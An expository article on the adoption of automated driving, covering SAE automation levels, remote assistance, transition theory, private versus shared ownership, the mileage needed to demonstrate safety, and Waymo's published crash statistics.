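# The transition to automated driving: how infrastructure, regulation and user trust shape adoption

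## Automated driving as a system of vehicles, roads, rules and people

Automated driving is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. In its two main forms, carmakers sell private cars that steer and control their own speed while a human driver supervises, and companies such as Alphabet's Waymo run taxi services in cars with nobody at the wheel. Both have entered a road system with existing streets, laws, companies and habits, and many researchers argue that safety depends on how the vehicles and all these parts of the system work together.

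### What a driverless taxi trip relies on

A passenger in San Francisco orders a driverless taxi through an app. The car arrives with an empty driver's seat, takes the passenger across the city and stops near the destination. Sensors and software on board monitor the surroundings, steer and brake, but much of what makes the trip possible is outside the car.

Part of the system is in the street, where a public authority has to maintain the lane markings and traffic signals. The operator surveys the area beforehand, so the car carries a detailed map to compare with what its sensors detect. A mobile data link connects the car to the operator's staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these remote workers do not drive or watch any car continuously. They answer requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their answers. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty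 at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. The median one-way delay on the link was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about two metres in 150 milliseconds, which would matter a good deal if the staff were steering but matters very little when they only give advice.

Staff sometimes have to do more than advise. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who needed to move a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, spent nearly another minute working with Waymo to switch off the automated driving, and drove the car into a nearby garage. Waymo says this took under three minutes in total. It relied on two resources outside the car, a guide for emergency responders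 and a specialist team at Waymo.

The trip also needs legal permission. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first allowed driverless testing and deployment in April 2018 and made its most significant changes since then on April 28, 2026, according to a hearing background paper from the California State Assembly (2026). Companies need separate permits to test and to deploy. The DMV's deployment rules also require a manufacturer to show that it can pay damages for deaths, injuries and property damage that its vehicles cause, through insurance, a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay) or self-insurance.

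Finally, the trip depends on how people behave. The passenger has to be willing to get in. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have to act predictably enough for the software to plan around them, and they have to read the car correctly. RoSPA's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a briefing from the British accident-prevention charity, points out that pedestrians often use eye contact or gestures to judge what a driver will do. A driverless car offers neither, and it may also slow down earlier than a human would. A pedestrian who misreads that caution may step out too soon.

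### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

Most laws and research papers describe automation with a scale from SAE International, an association of engineers. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. The international standards body ISO publishes an equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE, 2021), and lists it as due for revision. The scale is based on what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing a destination or route. Each level of the scale divides this task differently between a person and a system.

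| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited conditions |
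| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, says that anyone whom the system's maker expects to pay attention is still driving, even if the car is steering. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS performs the whole driving task for a sustained period without a human watching the road, though usually only in stated conditions. Emergency braking is outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

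The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions for which its maker designed it, covering roads, speeds, weather, hours and places. An ODD can include road features such as lane markings, roadside barriers and median strips. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. Where the lines have faded over a short stretch, the system can continue by using its digital map or following the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay unreadable for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

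That request begins the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of its ODD. At Level 3, a human performs the fallback. The person may look away from the road beforehand but must be able to notice an alert, much as someone can hear a telephone ring without listening for it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing the request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to perform the fallback itself by bringing the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. The quality of this stop varies. One car may pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and summon help, while another may simply stop in its lane.

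A manufacturer assigns a system's level according to its own design intent, and SAE International accepts that no complete set of tests could verify it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is therefore still the designated fallback. A higher level is also not necessarily harder to achieve. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather would be far harder to build. For this reason, SAE holds that an accurate description of a Level 1 to 4 system must include both its level and its ODD.

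SAE's levels also help clarify a recent dispute over remote staff. In a 2026 report on seven companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that firms still rely on remote workers to get cars through difficult situations, and said this raised questions about how autonomous the cars are. Under SAE's definitions, the answer depends on what the remote worker does. If a car stops for an object in its lane and a remote worker looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and clears the car to proceed, the worker is providing remote assistance and the system is still doing all the driving. If the system sometimes needs the remote worker to perform the fallback, it is Level 3. Waymo describes its own arrangement as assistance.

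### Private cars and driverless fleets

Partial automation (Level 2) in a private car differs from an ADS in a driverless fleet in nearly everything that follows from the levels. The owner of a partially automated car is its driver for the whole trip, and supervises the system, stays responsible and decides when to switch it on. SAE International notes that Level 3 and 4 systems are designed to enforce the limits of their ODD and to prevent engagement outside it. The definitions don't require this of Level 2 systems, so a driver may be able to use one on a road it wasn't designed for. The manufacturer can influence how the driver uses the system through the owner's manual and through cameras or sensors that check the driver's attention, but it does not manage the trip.

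A fleet operator manages the trip. It inspects the cars, chooses where and when to send them out, deals with breakdowns and answers to the police. Its customers are passengers and need not watch the road, so their trust matters mainly when they decide whether to ride, whereas a supervising driver's trust affects how closely that driver watches the road from minute to minute. Private cars with Level 3 systems fall in between, since the owner may stop watching but must still be ready to drive.

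### The sociotechnical view

Road transport is a sociotechnical system, meaning that technical parts, people, organisations and rules together produce its outcomes. The idea comes from the British coal mines of the late 1940s, where Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, studied the effects of mechanisation. Small groups of men had previously done the whole job of getting coal at their own place on the coalface. The mechanised "longwall" method split the job into separate tasks and spread them over successive shifts. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on their 1951 article, the new technology broke up the social structure of the work.

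Trist, Higgin and colleagues later applied the idea in north-west Durham pits with different levels of mechanisation, treating each production unit as a single socio-technical system. Another Tavistock project applied it in the Indian textile industry. These studies were all of workplaces, but Trist concluded in retrospect that change had to reach large-scale social systems as well as individual organisations.

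Historians and sociologists of technology also came to study technologies as parts of larger systems. In *Networks of Power* (1983), the American historian Thomas Hughes showed that the builders of electricity supply had to assemble companies, finance and legislation as well as generators and cables. London had access to much the same equipment as Berlin and Chicago, but its many local authorities kept its supply fragmented for decades. The Dutch scholar Frank Geels later paid more attention to users and their habits, and developed the multi-level perspective, a theory of how such systems give way to new ones.

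In a systems view of driving, whether the software drives well can be judged only for a particular setting. Identical software may be safe on a freshly painted motorway and unsafe on a worn one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters for AI, goes further, arguing that safety belongs to the complete system in its context of use and that claims about a component alone are "merely technical artifice". The paper also cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's point that individuals can make bad decisions, but those decisions lead to accidents only when the structure of the system allows it.

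Treating automated driving as a system helps identify failures that a driving test would miss. An automated taxi that stops exactly as designed can still block a street that an ambulance needs, and the outcome then depends on how quickly a police officer and a remote worker can move it. This approach also widens the choice of remedies. If drivers misuse a partially automated system, engineers could improve the software, the maker could monitor drivers more strictly, or a regulator could restrict how companies advertise it.

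### The argument and three meanings of "determine"

From this way of looking at driving, one can build an argument about what governs the technology's spread. It has four steps.

1. Automated vehicles work safely only in certain conditions.
2. Infrastructure and rules help to set those conditions.
3. People use the vehicles according to how far they trust them.
4. So infrastructure, regulation and trust determine whether automation is adopted safely.

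Step 1 restates the idea of an ODD. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London, made the same point to the Wilson Center. Following the historian David Mindell, he said that all so-called autonomous systems depend on particular things in the real world to function. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly for this reason.

Step 2 covers both physical conditions, such as lane markings, and legal ones. The 2026 rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, let the agency restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather when public safety requires it. Such an order narrows the conditions in which a car may drive, even if the car was designed to handle more. What the law allows may well differ from what a system can do. *A lack of meaningful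 human control for automated vehicles* (2025), which reports on a workshop of specialists from several fields, lists this mismatch among the main problems of deployment.

Step 3 concerns trust, which is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. According to *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), a study of drivers' first contact with automated vehicles in real traffic, people who trust too little leave the functions unused, while people who trust too much overestimate the system and may be unable to react in time. The argument therefore depends on calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do.

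Step 4 turns on the word "determine", and people who make the argument use it, or words like it, in at least three senses.

One claim is that safe adoption cannot happen without adequate infrastructure, regulation and trust. *Automated driving* (Noy, Shinar and Horrey, 2018) makes a similar claim about trust, saying that the benefits will come "only if" the technology is well designed, integrates well with its human users, and gains the trust of operators and the public. Calling these conditions necessary does not mean that safe adoption will follow once they are met. One clear case of safe adoption where a condition was missing would refute the claim.

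If step 4 is a claim of sufficiency, it means that safe adoption follows wherever infrastructure, regulation and trust are all adequate. *Passengers have a lot to say about self-driving cars* (2017), an opinion piece from Intel, which was selling the technology, comes close in wording when it names trust, regulation and technology as the three things that "will ultimately decide the fate" of autonomous cars. The four-step argument, however, has infrastructure instead of technology, so this reading has to assume either that capable software already exists or that good rules would bring it about. A place that had adequate infrastructure, regulation and trust but still saw adoption fail or do harm would be a counterexample.

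Better infrastructure, rules or trust make safe adoption more likely, as do other factors such as better software, lower prices or competent operators. RoSPA similarly holds that technology alone does not determine safety, and that regulation, maintenance, operation and public understanding "will also play a key part". A single counterexample cannot refute the claim that a factor has an influence. Testing that claim requires comparing places or periods that differ in one factor and are otherwise alike, and the size of any difference in outcomes matters as much as its existence.

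The three senses need not apply in the same way in every case. A driverless taxi service in California legally needs a permit, however much the public likes the cars. The owner of a partially automated car can switch the system on without official permission, and how safe that is depends heavily on what the owner believes the system can do.

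## How the change from human to automated driving is thought to happen

Researchers who study large technical changes most often use Frank Geels's multi-level perspective to explain how an established system, such as one built around human drivers, gives way to a new one. Geels attributes such a change to developments at three levels, which he calls the niche, the regime and the landscape, and to the effects of each level on the others.

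### Niche, regime and landscape

A niche is a protected space where people can develop a technology that could not yet survive in an ordinary market. A research grant or a parent company willing to lose money for years can provide the protection. The pioneers are often outsiders, such as start-ups or activists, who use the niche to find out what the technology is good for and who might want it.

The regime is the set of rules and institutions that hold the existing system together. For cars, these include traffic law, carmakers' design routines and the common assumption that an adult will learn to drive and own a car. Wesche and Hendriks (2026) explain in *Understanding Sustainability Transitions* why a regime is hard to shift. Companies have sunk money into factories and infrastructure. Decades of experience have made the established product cheap and good, and people have arranged their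 lives around it. Existing regulations also tend to favour established firms, which lobby to keep things as they are.

The landscape is the wider setting, which nobody inside the system can quickly change. It can change slowly, through population ageing for example, or suddenly, through a war or a pandemic. Either kind of change can put a regime under pressure and give a niche technology an opening.

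In this theory, a full transition has four phases. Pioneers first work on the new technology in niches while the existing system keeps improving in small steps. The technology then finds a small market, which brings in steadier money, and its makers settle on a standard design. In the third phase, it enters the mainstream and competes directly with the old system. How widely it spreads depends on its price and performance and on whether landscape pressure has weakened the regime. Finally, the new system replaces the old one, and agencies, professional standards and habits form around it.

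Geels traced the change from horse-drawn carriages to cars between 1860 and 1930. American cities were growing fast and depended on horses, which were expensive to feed and fouled the streets. From the late 1880s, electric trams replaced horse-drawn ones. The bicycle craze of the 1890s got people used to travelling alone and when they liked, and cyclists campaigned for smoother roads. Meanwhile, steam, electric and petrol cars were used in small niches such as racing, touring and city taxis. Petrol cars reached a mass market only after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and then cut its price with the moving assembly line. Cities paved streets and wrote traffic rules to suit cars, and cars eventually drew passengers from the trams too.

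The tram turned out to be an intermediate step between the horse and the car, though an observer in 1900 would have had good reason to expect it to be the horse's successor. The leading form of automated driving today could also turn out to be an intermediate step.

The theory is much more consistent with the claim that infrastructure, regulation and trust influence safe adoption than with the claim that they are enough to secure it, because all three belong to the regime or depend on it, and they change together with prices, company strategies and events outside transport.

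### Three pathways from 2015

In 2015, researchers on a project funded by Germany's Daimler and Benz Foundation applied the multi-level perspective to driverless cars and described three pathways, which they called evolution, revolution and transformation. The project had held six workshops between October 2012 and September 2014, where experts discussed studies from industry and academia.

On the evolution pathway, carmakers and their suppliers add one assistance function after another to the private car until the driver has nothing left to do. Carmakers usually introduce innovations this way because each step gives them something new to sell. The researchers expected two difficulties. Drivers would have to move from constant monitoring to only being available, which is hard to design for, and the new cars would share the road for a long time with cars under full human control.

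The revolution pathway starts with technology companies such as Google, which skip the intermediate steps and build a car without pedals or a steering wheel. The researchers admitted that these companies' business plans were unclear. They also noted that Google was hardly a small outsider, since it was new to cars but well established in information and communication.

Transformation was expected to come from start-ups and service companies running fleets of shared, on-demand vehicles. These vehicles would work with public transport, for instance by carrying people between home and a railway station. The start-ups would have difficulty paying for development before they could show anyone a working service.

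| Pathway | Main actors | Infrastructure and rules needed | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Start-ups and service companies | Local rules, data links and road measures within one operating area | Pilots within a few years |
| Revolution | Technology companies | Similar measures for some city blocks or selected highways | By the end of the 2010s |
| Evolution | Carmakers and suppliers | Measures across a large network of streets and highways, with safeguards for mixed traffic | Very long term, no date given |

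The order depends mainly on how large an area the vehicles have to cover. A fleet that stays in one district needs suitable rules and roads only there, whereas a private owner expects to drive anywhere. The researchers thought the pathways could develop at the same time.

### What had arrived by late 2026

Technology companies with taxi fleets were ahead by late 2026. Waymo had 3,000 cars in February and was still expanding its service area in the autumn. Lambert (2026) reported on 27 October, in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, that the company would open the new areas within a week. These were in and around Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, where Waymo's cars already ran with nobody in the driver's seat. The addition was about as large as Tesla's entire robotaxi area in Houston.

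Counts of cities differ partly because a "city" can mean a region or a single municipality. The five "cities" in Lambert's headline include the Bay Area, a region with many municipalities, and the Los Angeles extension reached Manhattan Beach, Redondo Beach and Torrance, each of which has its own city government. Square miles are also only a rough guide to how much a service is used, because a service with few cars in a large area may carry fewer passengers than one in a small, busy area.

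In China, technology companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai have also put driverless taxis on the streets of several large cities. *Driving change?* (Fraske, Weiser and colleagues, 2025) describes smaller projects in Europe, often with low speed limits, fixed routes or a safety driver on board. In Germany, the association of transport companies listed 63 projects with automated shuttles in 2024.

Private cars have followed the evolution pathway only part of the way. *Potential impacts of institutional dynamics on the development of automated vehicles* (Schippl, Truffer and Fleischer, 2022) found that the assistance systems then on sale did not go beyond Level 2, although the first Level 3 systems for motorway traffic jams seemed close. Automation in private cars is still mainly partial, with the owner supervising.

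The sequence forecast in 2015 correctly placed driverless fleets in limited areas before driverless private cars, but its dates were less reliable. In 2022, Schippl and colleagues cited a public Waymo service without a safety driver, but it operated only in a predefined part of Arizona. Driverless travel had arrived there roughly on time, but the broader change in how people travel was years late. The on-demand shuttles that the researchers expected first did appear, though many in Europe remained pilots.

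The forecast was less accurate about which companies would provide which services. Waymo is a technology company, as in the revolution pathway, but it runs the kind of on-demand fleet that the researchers had assigned to start-ups. Its taxis also compete for passengers and are not part of a public transport network. Evolution came last because the researchers counted only cars that needed no driver, but it would be far ahead if they had counted every car that can steer and control its own speed.

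### Why private cars may keep their place

In *The illusion of the shared electric automated mobility transition*, Milakis and Seibert (2024) expect most automated cars to be privately owned, although many companies and public authorities have presented these cars as a way to reduce car ownership. Milakis and Seibert distinguish ride-hailing, in which one customer has the vehicle for a trip, from ride-pooling, in which strangers travelling in the same direction share it. Most of the hoped-for reduction in traffic depends on pooling.

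On one account, the private-car regime absorbs electric motors and automation much like any other new component, and the main companies stay largely the same. For example, General Motors bought the automated-driving company Cruise, while Volvo, Renault and Nissan formed partnerships with Waymo. Pooling does not help carmakers keep their position in this way. Daimler and Ford both invested in pooled services, but by the end of the 2010s the industry was withdrawing because these services had not made the expected profits.

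Carmakers have good reason to be wary of car sharing. Milakis and Seibert cite an estimate that each shared car without a fixed parking station reduces new-car sales in Germany by three a year. Fleet operators also buy in bulk and bargain harder than households. The effect of ride-hailing on ownership is less clear. Researchers in the United States linked the arrival of Uber and Lyft to a 3% fall in vehicle registrations per head between 2005 and 2015, but their later study of 2011 to 2017 found an average rise of 0.7%, with large differences between urban areas.

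Users have several reasons to prefer a private automated car to a shared one. A Swiss study estimated the out-of-pocket cost of a private automated car at 0.17 francs per kilometre, half that of a shared automated taxi. In a survey in Israel and the United States, only 75% of respondents would have chosen a shared automated car even if it were free. Americans in four metropolitan areas valued a year's access to their own car at $16,890 and each shared alternative at less than $5. People also like to leave a child seat fitted in the car. In another American survey, about 79% of respondents did not want to share an automated taxi with strangers.

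Public authorities depend on cars for revenue. A study of Buenos Aires estimated that the city would lose between 6% and 17.9% of its transport-related taxes if 70% of automated electric vehicles were private, and between 25.8% and 57.4% if 70% were shared. Milakis and Seibert find only moderate pressure from the landscape to change this. Voters and governments worry most about congestion, pollution and accidents, and carmakers can answer that private electric and automated cars will deal with these problems.

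The case is plausible but less solid than the number of studies suggests. Much of the evidence on users comes from surveys about vehicles that the respondents had never tried. Milakis and Seibert also built their model first and then gathered literature to support it, starting with works they already knew. They defend this approach by arguing that a systematic review can reproduce the biases of existing research. They do report a contrary result from Switzerland, where 61% of respondents in one experiment preferred pooled automated vehicles and 39% preferred private ones. They suggest this may be because Switzerland already has well-developed public transport and a nationwide car-sharing system.

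Waymo's growth does not refute the argument, because its fleet can grow while most of its passengers keep their own cars, and riding alone in a taxi is not pooling. The argument would be weaker if many households in Waymo's service areas started selling their cars without replacing them.

### Habits and path dependence

Path dependence means that early steps in one direction make further steps in that direction easier, until the alternatives become hard to reach. Schippl and colleagues describe how this could happen with automated cars and public transport. If people can sleep or work in their own cars, some will stop taking the train. Operators in small towns then lose passengers and cut services, so more people need a car. Robotaxis could also start a shift in the opposite direction by bringing passengers to stations, which would make public transport and living without a car more attractive.

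Which of these begins depends partly on institutions, the sociological term for shared rules of all kinds, including laws, standards, values and what people take for granted. Schippl and colleagues concentrate on the last two because transport studies tend to overlook them. They note that the 2015 scenarios were developed with a similar approach, but without systematically examining how a change in values or habits might start a new path.

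Some German figures on people's access to cars, their use of them and their views on the place of cars in public life suggest that the car is losing ground. In large metropolitan areas 40% of households have no car, younger people in cities show slightly less interest in cars, and 81% of respondents in one survey saw an urgent need to change the transport system. But the number of registered cars grew by 14% between 2011 and 2021, and private households owned about 43 million cars, compared with about 24,000 vehicles in car-sharing schemes. In another survey, 56% of respondents tended to oppose making city centres car-free, while about 35% tended to support it.

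Schippl and colleagues conclude that both change and stability are plausible. Their figures give more support to continued use of the private car, though. Much of the evidence for change consists of opinions or of growth from a very small base, while the evidence for stability includes car purchases and kilometres driven. The main survey dates from 2017 and covers ordinary cars. Automated vehicles that people can summon and use without a driving licence might weaken habits that car-sharing has not changed, but data on human driving cannot show whether they will.

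### What trials on public roads have taught

Early steps may set the direction of the transition, so what cities learn from their first trials matters. Transition researchers hope for experiments that test a service and its rules as well as the vehicle, and that involve residents and officials in the design. The results should then spread as the people involved learn from the trial, other places repeat it under different conditions, and those with the power to change rules adopt what worked.

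Fraske and colleagues checked how far published trials live up to this. They found 346 papers in Scopus, read the abstracts, and kept 59 after reading the full texts of the most promising ones. Of these, 33 dealt closely with real-world experiments. Only nine papers explicitly focused on Germany, covering five cities or regions, despite those 63 shuttle projects. Most of what the operators learned had apparently not reached the research literature.

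Many of the published trials also focused narrowly on whether people accepted the vehicles, often using surveys before and after a ride. Non-users tended to be sceptical and people who had tried a vehicle were more favourable, but this reveals little about whether the service would suit a particular town or how it would affect other traffic. Most trials took place in urban areas, and few connected towns to the countryside. One exception was in the Norwegian Arctic, where researchers used their trial to question whether results from one location apply to another.

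Fraske and colleagues point out that Waymo's commercial operations show how mature the technology is but reveal little about other business models, since one company runs the whole service in its own way. Europe's many small trials could in principle supply that information if their organisers published comparable results.

The review may understate the size of the record. Its search covered one database, required some form of the word "sustainability" and looked for terms such as "living lab" and "pilot project". An engineering report on a road test could easily contain none of these words. The review also suggests that some results may have appeared in technical reports.

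### Objections to the theory

Critics of the multi-level perspective have long complained that a regime has no clear boundaries. For example, a driverless taxi challenges a regime defined as private car ownership but extends one defined as car travel in general. Researchers have responded by separating the tangible system, such as vehicles and roads, from the regime, which now refers only to rules and institutions. This makes the term easier to apply, but the analyst still has to decide which rules to include.

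Critics also say the theory neglects power, so that change seems to result from impersonal pressures. Later studies have paid more attention to lobbying, public debate and the strategies of established firms. Wesche and Hendriks give the example of German electricity. In 1997 the large utilities persuaded the government to propose lower payments for renewable power, but a coalition that included environmental groups, metalworkers, farmers and churches got parliament to reject the plan. A weaker coalition could have lost, so the theory's levels alone do not explain the outcome.

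Early versions of the theory also made change look like a victory of small outsiders over a rigid establishment. Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, used criticisms of this kind to distinguish four routes:

- In transformation, established firms adjust the system themselves under moderate pressure. (The 2015 scenarios use the word differently, for shared fleets.)
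- In reconfiguration, they adopt new components, which go on to alter the system as a whole.
- In technological substitution, a mature newcomer replaces a regime that the landscape has already weakened.
- In de-alignment and re-alignment, the old regime breaks down before any successor is ready, and several candidates compete until one prevails.

Wesche and Hendriks report that researchers increasingly see substitution as the exception. They add that technologies that fit existing systems, such as electric cars, have spread quickly, while innovations that require people to live differently, such as car-sharing, have remained small. Partial automation clearly fits existing systems, and driverless taxis fit fairly well too, because they use existing streets and replace a service that passengers already understand.

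These additions answer the charge of bias but worsen another problem. Because the theory now has four routes and allows sequences of them, it can accommodate almost any outcome once it has happened. In 1994 Germany's environment minister, Angela Merkel, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4% of the country's electricity, but by 2022 they supplied 44.6%. The multi-level perspective can explain the rise through the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, a change of government and falling prices for solar panels, but nobody in 1994 could have used it to predict the later events.

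Geels has replied to seven criticisms, including several of those above and the charge that the landscape is a catch-all for whatever the other levels do not cover. He presents the theory as a guide to what to ask about a case, not a formula for the answer. This is a fair defence of how historians use the theory, but it is less convincing for a city council that has to decide now whether to plan for fewer cars.

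A specific forecast made with the theory can still be proved wrong. Milakis and Seibert predict that shared vehicles will not displace private ones without a shock such as climate breakdown, a severe energy crisis or a strong political turn towards collective transport. This prediction would be wrong if car ownership fell steeply, without such a shock, across a large region where driverless taxis were common. Testing it requires defining beforehand how severe a crisis must be to count as a shock. A shock can also have the opposite effect, as when Americans became more reluctant to share rides during the COVID-19 pandemic.

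Comparing places could test the claim about institutions. If habits and expectations steer the technology, automated vehicles should strengthen public transport in a Swiss city and car travel in a car-dependent American one, even where the vehicles and prices are similar. The same result in both cities would count against the claim. The comparison would need several years of data on car ownership and public transport use, from before and after the vehicles arrived, because the American studies of Uber and Lyft show that the apparent effect can change with the period chosen.

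## What safe adoption means and how it is measured

Safe adoption means that automated vehicles, as people actually use them, cause less harm than the driving they replace. This includes harm from misuse, so a system that is safe with a careful driver can fail this test if enough of its owners are careless. Figures on car ownership and passenger numbers can show how far automated vehicles have spread, but they don't measure this harm.

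### Adoption, acceptance and appropriate use

Adoption means buying automated vehicles, switching the automation on or riding as a passenger. Acceptance means being willing to do these things. Someone may be willing to ride in a driverless taxi but live in a town that has none, and someone who bought a car for its boot space may never turn on its lane-centring system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reports that more than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered partial automation, but that most drivers switch such systems on only occasionally (IIHS, 2024). Sales figures therefore overstate adoption when it is measured in miles driven, and surveys of willingness do not measure adoption.

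Appropriate use is narrower than adoption. It means using a system where it works and in the way its design requires, which for partial automation includes watching the road. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced a vocabulary for the ways people and organisations depart from this, drawing largely on aviation:

- Use is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
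- Misuse is relying on automation too much, for example by reading messages while a Level 2 system steers.
- Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, often because false alarms have annoyed the user.
- Abuse is a fault of designers and managers, who automate a task without proper regard for what this does to the people left working with it.

The last term, abuse, could apply to a carmaker that lets drivers engage a motorway system on any street and does little to check that they are watching the road. Its customers' misuse of the system would partly result from that abuse. Parasuraman and Riley's sense of the term is easy to misread, because in ordinary speech the driver would be the one abusing the car.

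Disuse does no harm compared with ordinary driving, but it forgoes a benefit. Misuse can turn the benefit into a loss.

### How much misuse cancels the benefit

Suppose that manual driving has a crash risk of 1 per mile, in whatever unit is convenient. Correct use of the system has a relative risk of *c*, misuse has a relative risk of *m*, and a share *s* of the miles driven with the system on is misuse. The average risk with the system on is

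(1 − *s*)*c* + *sm*.

The benefit disappears when this average equals 1, which happens at

*s* = (1 − *c*)/(*m* − *c*).

In an invented example, correct use cuts the risk by a fifth (*c* = 0.8) and misuse doubles it (*m* = 2.0). The system then breaks even if drivers misuse it for 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, of miles. If they misuse it for 10% of miles, the average risk is 0.92 times the risk without the system. At 25%, it is 1.1 times that risk, so the system makes the roads less safe.

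The break-even share depends heavily on how dangerous misuse is. If misuse multiplied the risk by five, misuse on less than 5% of miles would cancel the benefit. A better system raises the break-even share, to 41% with *c* = 0.3 and *m* = 2.0. If even an inattentive driver were safer with the system than without it, no amount of misuse could cancel the benefit.

The formula is hard to fill in with real data because it requires knowing, for every mile, whether the system was on and whether the driver was watching. The results also have to be compared with manual driving on the same roads. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system used mainly on motorways will look safe compared with the average for all driving, even if it prevents no crashes.

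Driverless taxis have no supervising driver to misuse the system, so a fleet's crash rate measures the average risk directly if the fleet has driven enough miles.

### Why deaths need so many miles

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are rare. If they occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below *r* requires this chance to be at most 5%, so *rn* must be at least ln 20, or about 3. The fleet must therefore drive about 3/*r* miles without a death.

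In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* recounts. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

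The benchmark changes over time. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014 and was 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, the required distance falls to about 224 million miles, because a worse human record is easier to beat.

A fleet with one death in its record needs about 4.7/*r* miles instead of 3/*r*, or 435 million miles at the 2016 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 95% relative margin of error on a count of *k* events is roughly 1.96/√*k*, so estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the same rate.

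Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that a vehicle was safe before its release. Waymo's experience supports this conclusion. The company has now driven about as many miles as their simplest calculation required, but it reached that total by carrying paying passengers, so most of the evidence came after it had decided to deploy.

### The crash record of driverless taxis

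Nearly everything known about crash rates in driverless fleets comes from Waymo. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021 but does not require them to report mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers mileage for its driverless cars, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the other companies' fleets.

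Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated web page, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares Waymo's crashes on all roads except freeways with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
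| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These figures include crashes that were entirely the other party's fault. Waymo counts its own crashes from the federal reports and human drivers' crashes from state police records. Its cars spend more time in some districts than others, so it weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive.

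The estimated fall in serious crashes is based on very few events. The published percentages imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. At 95% confidence, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo also leaves out cases for which it has not obtained the police report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to about 91%.

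Waymo's safety advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with an expected 65. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 compared with 169, and now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

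An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar conclusion by another method. The three researchers, who worked for IIHS, read the description of every crash in federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they judged that only 159 would have been reported, including the doubtful cases.

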